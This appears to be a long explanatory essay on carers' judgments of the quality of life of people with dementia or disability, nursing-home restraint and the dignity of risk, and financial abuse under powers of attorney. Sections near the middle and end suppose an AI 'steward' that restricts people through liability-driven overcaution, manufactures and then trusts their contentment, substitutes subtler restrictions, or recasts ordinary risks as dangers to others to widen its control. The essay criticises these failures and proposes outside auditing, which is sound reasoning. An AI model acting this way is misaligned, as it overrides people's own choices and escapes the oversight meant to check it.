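Carers of people with dementia are familiar with the condition, but they also rate the quality of life of the people they look after lower than those people do themselves. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies in which a person with dementia and a carer rated the person's quality of life on the same questionnaire. Carers' ratings were 0.53 standard deviations lower, a moderate gap, when they gave their own opinion, but only 0.25 lower when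 they answered as they thought the person would.

Most of these studies asked carers either to predict the person's rating or to give their own, so other differences between the studies might explain the contrast. In a 2012 study, Bosboom and colleagues asked carers for both. People with Alzheimer's disease gave themselves an average of 34.7 on a scale from 13 to 52. Their carers predicted an average of 32.1, but their own ratings averaged 29.5. About half the gap between the carers' own ratings and those of the people they cared for therefore came from carers underestimating the person's answer. The other half was the difference between the carers' predictions and their own ratings, which shows that they knew the person would be more positive and disagreed.

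They probably disagree partly because people with dementia tend to compare themselves with their peers, while families compare them with how they used to be. Daniel may think he is doing well compared with the others at his day centre, but his daughter Ruth remembers him reading a novel a week. Neither comparison is a mistake, but Ruth's measures what he has lost, and he could still be enjoying his day.

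The gap between self-ratings and carers' own opinions also grows as dementia worsens, from 0.39 standard deviations in mild cases to 0.74 in moderate and 1.28 in severe ones, although the last figure rests on only four results. Carers may be getting worse at seeing what the person still enjoys, but people with severe dementia may also not notice their problems or not understand the questions. The ratings alone can't show which is happening, so someone also has to watch how the person eats, sleeps and responds to visitors.

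The evidence is mixed on whether professionals judge quality of life better than relatives. *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020), a Japanese survey, found that nurses' ratings were closer than families' ratings to those of the people with dementia themselves. But *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) pooled results on 1,290 ratings and found no overall difference between relatives and staff.

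### Four explanations

Someone imagining life with a disability may think only about what the disability would change. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* calls this the focusing illusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed, needed a machine to help her breathe and could swallow only puréed food. A stranger would probably picture the machine and the purée, but she also ran a psychotherapy practice and took her blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with her friends.

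Outsiders may also underestimate adaptation. People learn new skills, take up different goals and get used to things that once upset them. Focusing and underestimating adaptation both make predictions too gloomy, so a survey like the one of emergency staff cannot separate them, but they lead to errors about different periods. If focusing is the problem, outsiders will be wrong even about the first month, when a newly paralysed man can still enjoy a football match. Outsiders who overlook only adaptation may be right about that month but wrong about the fifth year.

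The locked-in patients who had been ill for longer were happier, which suggests that people adapt. However, Bruno and colleagues point out that unhappy patients may die sooner, leaving the happier ones to answer the survey. Because they surveyed each patient only once, their data fit either explanation.

Another possibility is that disabled people use the rating scale differently. "Seven out of ten" might mean "seven, considering that I can't walk". *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that people do shift their standards this way, but that research suggests it is not the main explanation. The locked-in survey limited the problem by asking patients to compare the present with their own best and worst times. Remembering the past as better than it was would have lowered their ratings.

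*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with motor neurone disease who use feeding tubes, argues that people asked about their quality of life name the good things they still have, and do not weigh the good against the bad as Albrecht and Devlieger thought. If so, a high rating is sincere, but it is weak evidence that the good outweighs the bad.

The last explanation is selective response, since people in despair seldom fill in questionnaires. It could account for much of the 72 per cent happiness rate among locked-in patients who answered. But even if every patient who didn't answer was unhappy, 28 per cent of those surveyed would still be happy. Selective response also cannot explain why people with dementia and their carers disagree about the same person's quality of life.

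### Sour grapes

Even an honest and accurate report of contentment might not settle how well someone's life is going. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they must be sour. Jon Elster used the fox to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to restricted options. Elster objects to how the fox formed his opinion, without tasting the grapes or thinking about them. The fox would have wanted them if the branch had been lower.

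The economist Amartya Sen worried that people who have been deprived for a long time learn to want very little. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, but far fewer widows than widowers described their health as poor, so a government that relied on their answers would have given widowers priority for medical care.

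Martha Nussbaum judges a preference by whether the thing preferred is good for the person. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the fox's preference is a problem because going without the grapes is worse for him, however he came to prefer it. This requires a view of what is good for people, so Nussbaum lists the capabilities that a flourishing life needs. Early versions of the list included using all five senses, which implied that no deaf or blind person could flourish. Since about 2000 it has referred to being able to use the senses, without requiring all of them. The change was an improvement, but the original wording shows how easily people can mistake abilities they have for abilities everyone needs.

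### Barnes on testimony

Some philosophers and psychologists say that a paralysed woman who calls her life good has merely lowered her expectations. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replies that this reasoning is circular, because it dismisses the woman's testimony by assuming that disability makes life worse, which is the question in dispute. They need independent evidence, and without it they may only be repeating their own prejudices.

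The argument has force because everyone adapts. New parents give up sleep, money and evenings out, change their minds about what matters, and say they would not go back. Few people tell them they are deceiving themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that whatever test we use for adaptive preferences, we should apply it to disability in the same way as to parenthood or moving abroad. *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* (Stramondo, 2021) adds that neither of the common accounts of adaptive preferences, based on autonomy and well-being, justifies dismissing disabled people's ratings of their own lives as a group.

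The long-term surveys, which found that satisfaction fell after people became disabled, also rely on disabled people's own ratings, so critics can't use them as the independent evidence Barnes asks for. Anyone who cites the surveys as evidence that disability makes life somewhat worse must also accept their evidence that most disabled people live good lives.

Even given Barnes's reply, some reports are more reliable than others. A woman blind from birth is an authority on whether she enjoys her life, but a weaker one on whether she would enjoy it more if she could see. Sighted people are no better placed to make that comparison. Barnes limits her argument to physical disabilities. Dementia can damage the abilities a person uses to assess her own life, so Daniel's cheerful answer needs more checking than Panzarino's would.

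### Telling adaptation from resignation

Suppose Ruth took away Daniel's car keys, and a year later he says he never much liked going out. He may have found that he prefers the radio, or he may be playing down something he can no longer have. Ruth could look for three things to tell which.

Daniel's opinion counts for more if he knows what he is giving up. The locked-in patients remembered walking and talking, so they could compare their lives before and after. Daniel may have forgotten what an outing is like, but Ruth can take him to his brother's for the afternoon and see how he reacts.

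The way to test whether someone has stopped wanting a thing only because it was out of reach is to make it available. If Ruth offers a lift every Saturday and Daniel keeps choosing the radio, his choice is much better evidence of what he wants than a remark he made when he had no way of going. The offer has to be easy to accept and easy to reverse, because change has its own drawbacks. Some disabled people turn down a cure partly because it would disrupt a life they have already built.

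*Control of the options.* When someone makes peace with the effects of a stroke, nobody who caused the loss benefits. But a care home that cancels outings to save money does benefit when residents decide they would rather stay in. Ruth's life is also easier if Daniel never asks to go out, so it would be better for his brother to ask him whether he wants to. Her interest doesn't prove that Daniel's contentment is false, but she should want stronger evidence before relying on it.

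Carers cannot always run these tests. Nobody can give a locked-in man a month of walking to see if he still prefers his present life. But his carers can offer smaller things, such as a better communication device or a trip to the sea, and find out whether he still wants them even though he has stopped asking.

How much weight the man's answer deserves also depends on the decision being made. If he says he is happy, that is a strong reason not to treat his life as hardly worth saving, but a poor reason not to buy him the device.

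### Two mistakes an AI steward could make

None of these writers discusses an AI steward, but one could go wrong in both directions. It might rate ordinary human lives as poor because people, unlike it, forget most of what they read, think slowly and can hold only one conversation at a time. By focusing on these limits, it would repeat the stranger's mistake about Panzarino. If its list of goods included perfect memory, it would conclude that no human being had ever flourished. It might then press people to accept unwanted enhancements, or give their lives less weight when medicine or electricity ran short.

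People have never had an AI steward's abilities, so they would not even have had to adapt to lacking them. In this respect they would be more like people disabled from birth, who in one study that Hiller cites were more satisfied than people who became disabled later. The steward could guard against misjudging people's lives by recording separately, as Bosboom's carers did, what it thinks of a person's life and what it expects the person to say. Where the two differ, it should ask the person before it acts.

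The opposite mistake would be to accept contentment that the steward itself had produced, as it might under the self-government charter. The test of control would nearly always count against such contentment, because the steward would have set most of the options, and enfeeblement would make informed comparison harder. If the steward also supplied people's income and ran the survey, they would depend on the one recording their answers, as does the man whose wife writes down his blinks.

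People outside the steward's control should therefore ask the questions, and the alternatives should stay open whatever the answers are. If a town is happy without its own council, that is a good reason for the steward not to impose one, but it doesn't justify stopping residents from starting one.

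## Dignity of risk and the reduction of physical restraint in nursing homes

Carers who underestimate how much a frail old woman enjoys her life are likely to underestimate what she loses when they stop her from walking. In the 1980s, staff in American nursing homes routinely tied residents to beds and chairs, mainly to prevent falls. Over the next 25 years they almost stopped, so the history of restraint is unusually good evidence of what happens when carers protect people less.

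One argument against restraint is the dignity of risk, the idea that respecting people includes letting them take reasonable risks.

### Growth, choice and insult

The idea of dignity of risk began with younger people. *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses the standard term of the time, described how Denmark and Sweden treated people with intellectual disabilities. Robert Perske, who ran a charity in Omaha, had visited both countries on a study tour. The Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* credits him with bringing the concept back to America.

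In Stockholm, youth clubs gave full membership only to people who could find their own way to the clubroom in the city centre. Leaders sometimes held an event in an unfamiliar district and expected members to get home alone by asking strangers and working out the buses. In Örebro, Perske watched a young man with Down's syndrome operate a punch press that could have crushed his hand. A foreman there taught deaf workers to watch their lathes closely because they could not hear when a machine was about to break. Perske wanted people to have a "fair and prudent share" of risk, which he judged by the risks others accepted in the same kind of factory or house.

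Perske's argument combines three claims. The first is that risk helps people grow, since someone who has found her way home once can probably do it again. The second is that choice has value in itself. Perske met Bö and Marie, two workers with spastic paralysis who were in love and hoped to live together. Their plan might have failed, but the staff respected it because it was theirs. The third is that overprotection insults the person protected and teaches others to think less of them. When a ten-year-old boy got lost in freezing woods near his institution, two teenage residents had to wait for permission to join the search, and then they found him. The staff realised only afterwards that 75 other teenagers there could have helped.

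The claim about growth mostly fails for Daniel, who will not remember a new bus route however often he gets lost on it, so nobody should leave him in a strange part of town for his own good. A weaker version holds, because walking helps him keep the strength he has. His choices still matter as long as he wants things, though they count for less when he can't understand the danger. The claim about insult holds up best, because tying a man to a chair in a corridor degrades him even if he has stopped noticing. The dignity of risk is therefore a good reason to let someone in permanent decline keep taking the risks he already takes, but not to add new ones.

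### How American homes stopped using belts

In December 1989 the Senate Special Committee on Aging held a symposium on restraint, published as *Untie the Elderly* (1990). Senator John Heinz described Mr H, an 83-year-old recovering from a broken hip, who kept trying to walk alone between his wheelchair, his bed and the bathroom. He fell one evening and again the next day, when he cut his head slightly. Staff then belted him into a chair, where he tugged at the belt and begged passers-by to untie him. A nurse told him the belt was for his own good, and Heinz believed she meant it.

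The committee estimated that homes used some form of restraint on half of all residents. Congress had already passed the Nursing Home Reform Act in 1987, which gave residents a right to be free from physical or chemical restraints "imposed for purposes of discipline or convenience" and not needed to treat medical symptoms. States had to enforce it from autumn 1990. Homes run by the Kendal Corporation in Pennsylvania had shown that care without physical restraints was possible, having managed without them for about 16 years.

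The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees nursing homes, reported yearly figures in *Release of Report* (2008). The 2016 figure comes from *Reducing Restraints of Seniors in Nursing Homes* (2018), a leaflet by the campaign group LTCCC.

| Year | Residents in daily physical restraints |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 21.1% |
| 1994 | 20.1% |
| 1997 | 14.9% |
| 2000 | 10.0% |
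| 2004 | 7.3% |
| 2007 | 5.0% |
| 2016 | about 1% |

The Senate committee counted any form of restraint, whereas CMS counted only daily physical restraint, so the two figures do not show that restraint use halved between 1989 and 1991.

The law seems to have changed little in its first few years of enforcement, but restraint use then halved between 1994 and 2000. CMS credits the fall to better training, research, inspections and the publication of each home's restraint rate. But it did not adopt the quality measures for publication until late 2003, so publication can explain only the later part of the fall. In 2008 eight states had average restraint rates below 2 per cent while one was still above 10 per cent, which suggests that habit mattered more than residents' needs.

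### Did restraints prevent injuries?

Many staff and families believed that belts kept people safe. In 1992 Tinetti and colleagues tested this in 12 nursing facilities in Connecticut. They followed 397 residents who were mobile and unrestrained at the start of the one-year study. Staff restrained 122 of them at some point, and 21 of those (17 per cent) suffered a serious injury from a fall, compared with 15 of the other 275 (5 per cent).

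Staff may have restrained the people who were already most likely to fall, which would make belts look worse than they were. If so, adjusting for other risk factors should have lowered the odds ratio, but it raised it from about 3.6 to 10.2 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 36.9). The interval is so wide that the size of the effect is very uncertain. Among residents who fell more than twice, the injury rates were fairly close, at 20 per cent with restraints and 16 per cent without. The study is good evidence that belts gave little protection, and weaker evidence that they caused injuries.

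*Effect of a Guideline-Based Multicomponent Intervention on Use of Physical Restraints* (Köpke, Mühlhauser and colleagues, 2012) describes a randomised trial in 36 German nursing homes, a design that avoids the problem of staff choosing whom to restrain. German law already required that residents could move freely, but *Evaluation of an evidence-based guidance on the reduction of physical restraints* reports that in an earlier survey of 30 homes, the share of residents in restraints ranged from 4 to 59 per cent.

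In half the homes, the researchers ran sessions for all nursing staff, gave selected nurses extra training, and supplied material for residents, relatives and legal guardians. They told staff that they could stop using restraints without first finding an alternative to each one. The other homes got brochures and a short talk. Observers who did not know which homes had received the training then visited three times in a day.

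At the start, both groups of homes restrained about 31 per cent of residents. Six months later the figure was 22.6 per cent in the homes with training and 29.1 per cent in the others, a difference of 6.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 12.4). Most of these restraints were bed rails. Datalign's guide to the American measure lists belts, limb ties and chairs that stop residents from standing up, but not bed rails, so the German and American rates are not comparable.

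Residents did not fall more often in the homes with training, where 23.1 per cent fell and 1.4 per cent broke a bone in a fall, compared with 26.1 and 1.9 per cent in the other homes. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is reassuring for a home's manager, but it is weaker evidence about any one resident. The training freed only about six or seven residents in every hundred from restraint. If two of those had fallen as a result, the overall rate would have risen by two percentage points, and the trial could not rule out an increase of that size.

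Cochrane's *Interventions for preventing and reducing the use of physical restraints* (2023) reviewed 11 studies with 19,003 participants. (Three of its four authors had worked on the German trial.) Four of the studies tested changes to a whole home's policy and culture. There is moderate-certainty evidence that these changes cut the number of residents in restraints by 14 per cent and the number in belts by 46 per cent. According to a press release on Newswise, the overall effect was 236 residents in restraints per thousand instead of 274. There is only low-certainty evidence that such changes make little or no difference to falls. Studies of staff education alone had inconsistent results.

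One of the reviewed studies found, with high certainty, that reducing restraint made little or no difference to quality of life, though opponents of restraint might have expected a clear improvement. The average may hide an improvement among the residents who were freed, since most residents in any home wore no restraint belt to begin with. So far, the trials give stronger support to the claim that homes can remove restraints safely than to the claim that doing so makes residents happier.

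### Drugs, alarms and locked doors

Staff can also keep a resident in her chair by sedating her. In the German trial, staff in the homes with training did not switch to sedation. The share of residents taking antipsychotics in those homes was 30.9 per cent at the start and 30.6 per cent six months later. Cochrane concludes, with moderate certainty, that changing a home's policy to reduce restraint probably makes little or no difference to antipsychotic prescriptions.

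National figures are harder to interpret. According to CMS, the share of long-stay residents taking antipsychotics fell from 23.9 per cent in late 2011 to 14.2 per cent in mid-2025. Antipsychotics therefore did not replace physical restraints in those years, but the data begin after most restraints had been removed and cannot show whether drugs replaced them in the 1990s. The measure also excludes residents with schizophrenia, so a home could improve its score by diagnosing schizophrenia more often. In 2025 CMS announced that it would add insurance claims data to make the measure more accurate. The measure also omits other drugs that can sedate. KFF's *Nursing Facilities, Staffing, Residents and Facility Deficiencies, 2009 Through 2016* reports that 63 per cent of residents took some psychoactive medication in 2016, though many of them were presumably taking antidepressants they needed.

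These figures do not measure whether alarms or locked units replaced belts. Both the American and the German definitions of restraint cover only things on or near the resident's body, so a locked ward door does not count. A mat that rings when a man stands up need not confine him, but he is hardly freer than Mr H if a nurse sits him down again every time it rings.

### Why carers protect too much

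A carer who gets blamed for accidents but never for lost freedom has a reason to restrict people too much, even if she is kind. If Mr H had broken his other hip, the home would have recorded the injury, the date and the name of the nurse on duty, but nobody would have filed a report about his legs wasting while he sat in a restraint belt for two years.

At the Senate symposium, speakers disagreed about how much legal risk nursing homes faced. Alan Hunt, a lawyer who had reviewed the cases, said that using restraints had led to more successful lawsuits than not using them. In Alabama, a court had awarded $2.5 million after an 86-year-old woman strangled in a restraint vest of the wrong size. Hunt also chaired Kendal's board, so he was not a neutral source. A risk manager from the nursing home chain Hillhaven had told the symposium that courts kept imposing liability where none had existed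 before. Hunt conceded that lawsuits were rare partly because the injury or death of a frail old person brought little in damages. Another speaker pointed out that a payment system under discussion would reward homes for having residents in restraints.

Köpke and colleagues found that the worries of families and legal guardians were an important obstacle to removing restraints, and that support from head nurses helped.

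The best remedy is probably to make lost freedom as visible as accidents. CMS did this by counting restraints and publishing each home's rate. Marshall Kapp, another lawyer at the symposium, proposed a presumption against restraint, so that anyone who wanted to restrain a resident would have to justify it. Both measures work only for the restrictions they name, and a home under pressure may turn to other restrictions.

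### Weighing a daily walk

Vera, an invented nursing home resident of 86, walks round the garden for forty minutes every day. Suppose her doctor puts her chance of breaking a bone in a fall this year at 6 per cent if she keeps walking and 4 per cent if staff keep her in a chair. (In the German trial, 4 to 5 per cent of residents had broken a bone in a fall during the previous year.) Keeping her in a chair would not remove the risk, because she could still fall while getting out of bed or going to the toilet. *A Tool Kit to Prevent Senior Falls*, an older American fact sheet, reports that about 35 per cent of fall injuries in nursing homes occur among residents who cannot walk.

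Vera's walks therefore add two percentage points to her yearly risk of a fracture. In a home with fifty residents like her, banning walks would prevent an average of one fracture a year, and the residents would lose 18,250 walks over the same period.

Suppose, pessimistically, that every extra fracture is a broken hip and that 55 per cent of them are fatal, the death rate in the dementia study Francis cites. The walks would then add 1.1 percentage points to Vera's chance of dying this year. If she would otherwise live about two more years, they would shorten her life by eight days on average. In return she gets 243 hours in the garden, but she also takes on a nearly 1 in 100 chance of breaking her hip and surviving, perhaps in pain and unable to walk again.

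Whether the walk is worth the risk depends on how much Vera values it. If the garden is the best part of her day, it seems well worth it. If she goes out only because the staff send her, eight days is too much to give up. The answer could also change if her bones were so brittle that walking added thirty points of risk instead of two. Staff should first look for ways to make the walk safer. If a companion halved the added risk, a ban would take away 36,500 walks for each fracture it prevented. Sitting also weakens muscles and bones, so the chair may protect her less each year.

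### When may an AI overrule someone?

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, set out when it is right to overrule a competent adult for her own good, as part of a theory of how AI systems can benefit people. In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that she steps onto the downtown train, and the other pulls her off. He is justified because four conditions hold:

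1. He knows what she would choose if she were well informed and thought about it.
2. She is unaware of a fact that would change her choice.
3. He cannot tell her in time for her to choose for herself.
4. The burden he puts on her does not outweigh the risk he saves her from.

He would fail the last condition if he injured her or stopped the whole train from leaving.

The nurse who belted Mr H probably failed at least two of these tests. Staff had warned him about falling, so he knew the danger unless he had forgotten the warnings, and a belt is a heavy burden to impose because of a small cut. If dementia had made him forget every warning, the case would depend on what he would have wanted and whether the restraint was proportionate to the risk. Taking his arm when he stood up would be much easier to justify as proportionate than tying him down all day.

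An AI system that can talk to people at any hour can nearly always tell someone that she is on the wrong train, so the third condition would seldom hold. A more capable system should therefore have fewer excuses for overruling people, though it may sometimes have to refuse to help them, as Christian argues. It could still misjudge the first condition by trusting its own prediction of what someone would choose on reflection.

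An AI steward could also inherit the nursing homes' incentives. A family can sue an AI company if a man breaks his leg on a hike its system recommended, but nobody complains if the system talks ten thousand people out of hiking. The company might therefore make its system far more cautious than users would want, without anyone intending to restrict them. A steward with the same bias could restrict a whole country. CMS's remedy suggests that people outside the steward's control should record what it forbids, to whom and for how long, and publish the totals. They should also watch for substitutes, because a steward that is not allowed to ban hiking could make permits tedious to get or persuade people that they never liked hiking.

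Perske's claim about growth matters more here than for Daniel, because people whom AI has merely surpassed can still learn. A town that runs its own buses badly for a year may run them well the next. Perske's way of measuring a fair share of risk is harder to apply, since he compared disabled people with their neighbours. If a steward made most of life extremely safe, an ordinary bicycle ride might look reckless by comparison. A better measure would be the risks people accept for themselves when they know the facts.

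### Risks that fall on other people

Vera's walk endangers almost nobody else. Ruth had a much stronger reason to take away Daniel's car keys, because he might have hit a child who had not agreed to the risk. The same distinction applies in nursing homes. The Hillhaven manager pointed out that an aggressive resident can injure others. London and Heidari would also limit people's freedom to follow their own plans where it would restrict other people's basic entitlements.

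Some risks are irreversible for everyone. Suppose a laboratory wanted to do research that carried a 2 per cent yearly chance of releasing a virus that would kill all humans. The figure is the same as Vera's added risk of a fracture, but over 35 years it amounts to a slightly more than even chance of extinction. The scientists could not accept this risk on everyone else's behalf, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. A steward that stopped them would not be treating them like children, since a human government ought to stop them too.

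A steward that wanted more control would have a reason to describe ordinary risks as dangers to others. Kapp's presumption is useful here too. The steward should have to show independent people that the danger does fall on others and that nothing milder would prevent it. Evidence against one university experiment might justify stopping it, but not closing the university.

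## Financial abuse by trusted carers and the checks against it

Carers who want an elderly person's money are often relatives. Filial support laws require adult children to support their parents, but the law also has to deal with children who take their parents' money. Because a dishonest carer can seem as kind as an honest one, lawmakers rely on checks that apply to all carers.

### How a power of attorney works

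A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act for them. Suppose Daniel signed one at seventy-six, while he still had mental capacity, giving Ruth control of his bank account. When she signs a cheque for him, the bank treats it as his.

Many American states have adopted versions of NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law written by a national body of state-appointed lawyers. Under the Act, a power takes effect as soon as the principal signs it, unless he chooses a later date or event. A "springing" power, for example, might begin only when a doctor certifies that he can no longer manage his affairs. In a survey of lawyers, 61 per cent said their clients preferred immediate powers and 23 per cent said springing ones. The drafters reasoned that anyone fit to hold a springing power should be fit to hold an immediate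 one. The delay also protects Daniel only while he is well and could keep an eye on Ruth himself.

Daniel can revoke the power while he has capacity. He needs to tell Ruth and the bank, because a bank that doesn't know he has revoked it may go on accepting her signature in good faith. If he signs a new power for his brother, Ruth's stays in force unless the new document revokes it. The power ends when Daniel dies, but it doesn't expire with time, so a document he signed at sixty would still be valid at ninety.

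Traditionally, an agent's authority ended when the principal lost capacity, since he could no longer supervise or dismiss her. That made the document useless when most people needed it. A durable power continues after the principal loses capacity, and the 2006 Act makes every power durable unless the document says otherwise. The drafters assumed that most people would rather choose an agent than have a court appoint a guardian. The drawback is that Ruth keeps her authority after Daniel can no longer read a bank statement or revoke the power.

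### How a carer takes the money

In an invented example, Joan, an 84-year-old widow, breaks her wrist, and her nephew Keith moves in to help. He shops, cooks and drives her to the hospital, and soon she can't easily manage without him. He starts answering her telephone and tells her friends that she is resting. When a neighbour who used to help with her bills visits, Keith tells Joan afterwards that the neighbour was asking about her will. After a few months, nearly everything Joan hears about her money comes from Keith.

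He then asks for a power of attorney to pay the bills, which is a sensible request. He reimburses himself for petrol, and later pays himself for his time. Joan gives him her car because she no longer drives. He adds his name to her savings account for convenience, which may mean the balance goes to him when she dies. Finally, he drives her to a lawyer he has chosen and stays in the room while she leaves him the house. By now she fears that if she refuses, he will leave and she will end up in a nursing home.

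Almost every step could be innocent. Honest carers drive people to lawyers, and old women give cars to nephews they love. A friend who saw only one of these steps would probably do nothing. If the friend asked Joan whether she was happy with Keith, Joan's answer would reflect contentment that Keith had helped to produce.

### How common is it?

For the National Elder Mistreatment Study, Ron Acierno and colleagues telephoned a random sample of 5,777 Americans aged 60 or over. In their 2010 report, 5.2 per cent of respondents described current financial abuse by a relative, such as spending their money without permission or forging their signature. Fewer reported emotional abuse (4.6 per cent) or physical abuse (1.6 per cent) in the past year.

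*National Elder Mistreatment Study Wave II* (Hernandez-Tejada, Acierno and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 774 older adults. Those who had suffered financial mistreatment in the past year were more likely to have depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and anxiety, and the link with depression was particularly strong when a relative was responsible. The survey can't show which came first, since depression may also make people easier to exploit financially.

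Reported rates elsewhere vary widely. In *Prevalence and Associated Factors of Elder Mistreatment in a Rural Community*, 39 of 2,000 older people in rural China, or 2 per cent, reported financial exploitation in the past year. In *Factors associated with elder abuse and neglect in rural Uganda*, the figure was 91.3 per cent among outpatient clinic patients aged 80 or over. Clinic patients may differ from their neighbours, but the two studies probably did not measure the same thing. Hancock, Pillemer and colleagues (2022), in *Psychometric Properties of a Novel Measure of Financial Abuse of Older Adults*, note that few validated measures of financial abuse exist.

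Definitions explain part of the variation. *Elder Mistreatment and its Subtypes across Different Sociodemographic and Socioeconomic Groups*, a study of Chinese Americans, defines financial exploitation as the illegal or improper use of an older person's funds, property or assets. Its broad count included anyone who answered yes to any of 17 questions. Its strict count left out three of those questions, including whether someone had "felt entitled to use your money". A son can feel entitled to his mother's savings without touching them, but many thefts within families probably start with that feeling.

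Reported rates of financial abuse also vary with who is asked. *Global approaches to older abuse research in institutional care settings*, a review of studies in care homes, cites one study in which 71.9 per cent of residents' relatives reported financial abuse by staff, and another in which 32.8 per cent of residents said they had experienced it in the past six months. Rates based on what staff said they had seen were about 2 to 3 per cent in some studies, and fewer than 1 per cent of staff admitted doing it themselves. The studies covered different homes, so the figures do not show who was right, but a researcher who asked only staff would find very little abuse.

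Surveys of people living at home probably undercount financial abuse. Burnes, Hancock and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated Incidence and Factors Associated With Risk of Elder Mistreatment*, followed older New Yorkers from 2009 to 2019 but recruited only people who were cognitively intact. This would have excluded Daniel, and if researchers had telephoned Joan, Keith would have answered. Official records miss even more cases. When researchers in New York compared survey answers with agencies' files in 2011, they estimated that agencies knew of about one in 44 cases of financial exploitation. Vincenti and Steinman (2020), in *Family Dynamics and Elder Financial Exploitation by Family-Member Powers-of-Attorney Agents*, write that relatives are the largest group of perpetrators and often misuse powers of attorney. They add that family privacy and dependence lead to underreporting and few prosecutions.

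### When courts presume undue influence

If Joan leaves Keith her house, a court may have to decide whether the choice was hers. Keith is allowed to ask and even plead for the house, but his influence is undue if it replaces her free choice. This is hard to prove because the pressure usually happens in private, and Joan, the best witness, may be dead.

Many American courts presume undue influence when the recipient of a gift had a relationship of trust with the giver and the circumstances are suspicious, such as when the recipient chose the lawyer and gained far more than the giver's other relatives. The recipient then has to produce evidence that the gift was the giver's own choice. It helps if the giver took advice from a lawyer who had no connection with the recipient and met the giver alone.

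English courts apply a similar presumption to lifetime gifts that call for an explanation, but not to wills. They automatically treat some people as having influence over others, including solicitors over clients and parents over young children. They don't automatically treat grown children as having influence over their parents, so anyone challenging a parent's gift to a grown child must first prove that the parent placed trust in the child. California presumes undue influence in many gifts from dependent adults to paid carers, but exempts gifts to close relatives. Such leniency is reasonable because most parents want their children to inherit, but it also means that the largest group of offenders faces the least legal suspicion.

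Brooke Astor's case shows how long abuse can go on even in a prominent family. Astor, a New York philanthropist with Alzheimer's disease, had a fortune of well over $100 million, which her only child, Anthony Marshall, managed. In 2006 Marshall's son Philip asked a court to replace his father, with support from Astor's friends, including David Rockefeller and Henry Kissinger. Under a settlement that October, another friend took over her care and a bank took over her money. She died in 2007, aged 105.

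In 2009 a jury convicted Marshall of several crimes, including grand larceny for giving himself a retroactive raise of about $1 million for managing Astor's affairs. It also convicted a lawyer, Francis Morrissey, of forging her signature on a change to her will. The defence argued that Astor knew what she was doing and wanted to provide for her son. The prosecution argued mainly that she no longer understood such decisions, rather than that someone had pressured her into them. Carers can exploit poor understanding and vulnerability to pressure at the same time. Philip Marshall could act because he was outside the arrangement and found a court willing to hear him. He also had the support of a Rockefeller, and few victims have such a prominent ally.

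### The checks, and what they cost honest carers

An agent under a power of attorney is a fiduciary. In Wyoming's statute, reproduced by CounselStack, an agent must act within the scope of her authority whatever the document says. Unless the document provides otherwise, she must also act loyally, avoid conflicts of interest, take reasonable care and record what she receives and spends. For Ruth, keeping records includes saving the receipts for her father's soup. The records also protect her if her uncle accuses her of stealing. Under the 2006 Act, she normally has to show them only if Daniel, a court or certain officials ask. *The Durable Power of Attorney*, a 2012 article, adds that agents' duties are less well defined than those of other fiduciaries, which can cause trouble even for honest agents.

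The Act is stricter about powers that could use up the principal's property or change who inherits it. Daniel must expressly authorise Ruth to make gifts or name new beneficiaries, because a general grant of authority does not cover either. Even then, an agent who is not his spouse, ancestor or descendant may not give themselves his property unless the document allows it. This default ban applies to Keith, Daniel's nephew, but not to Ruth, his daughter. These rules also reduce flexibility. If Daniel gave his grandson money every birthday but forgot to authorise gifts, even an honest Ruth would have to stop the payments.

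Daniel could also appoint his brother as a second agent, but NCCUSL advises against it in most cases. Either agent may act alone unless the document requires otherwise, so Daniel would have two people to watch, and they might fight over his money. Requiring both signatures would make theft harder, but Ruth might then be unable to pay for an urgent repair while her uncle was on holiday. The law does not require co-agents to monitor each other, but an agent who knows of a breach must tell the principal or, if the principal lacks capacity, take reasonable steps to protect him.

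Courts often require guardians to buy a bond. If a guardian steals, the insurer repays the loss up to a limit and then tries to recover the money from the guardian. The old person's estate usually pays the yearly premium. An honest daughter who is poor and has bad credit may be unable to get a bond. Agents under a power of attorney seldom need one.

Banks can notice theft while it is still happening. Since 2018 federal law has protected trained staff who report suspected exploitation in good faith, and brokers may temporarily hold suspicious payments. In an evaluation by Virginia Tech, staff trained by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, saved customers 16 times as much money as untrained staff did. However, much of what bank staff stop is fraud by strangers. Theft by a daughter looks much less suspicious, because she can present it as an ordinary expense such as a new roof.

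False alarms are the main drawback of bank software that flags suspected theft. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents steal. If the software flags 40 of the thieves and one in ten of the honest agents, 95 of the 135 people it flags will be innocent. The bank should ask questions before freezing an account, because an honest carer may need the money that afternoon to pay a nurse.

Finally, a court can demand accounts and remove an agent. Under the 2006 Act, relatives, carers and protective agencies can ask the court to review an agent's conduct. If the court appoints a guardian for Daniel's property, Ruth must also answer to the guardian, but she keeps her authority unless the court limits or ends it. However, someone has to bring the case, and a quarrelsome brother can use the same procedure to use up an honest agent's time and savings.

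Courts also do not always read the accounts they demand. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office examined 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. In 12 of them, the courts had failed to oversee the guardians properly. The office selected cases of abuse, so they do not show how often oversight works. In a 2016 Cochrane review of trials of ways to prevent elder abuse, Philip Baker and colleagues found too little trustworthy evidence to tell whether any of them reduced it. The case for most of these checks rests more on how theft happens than on measured results.

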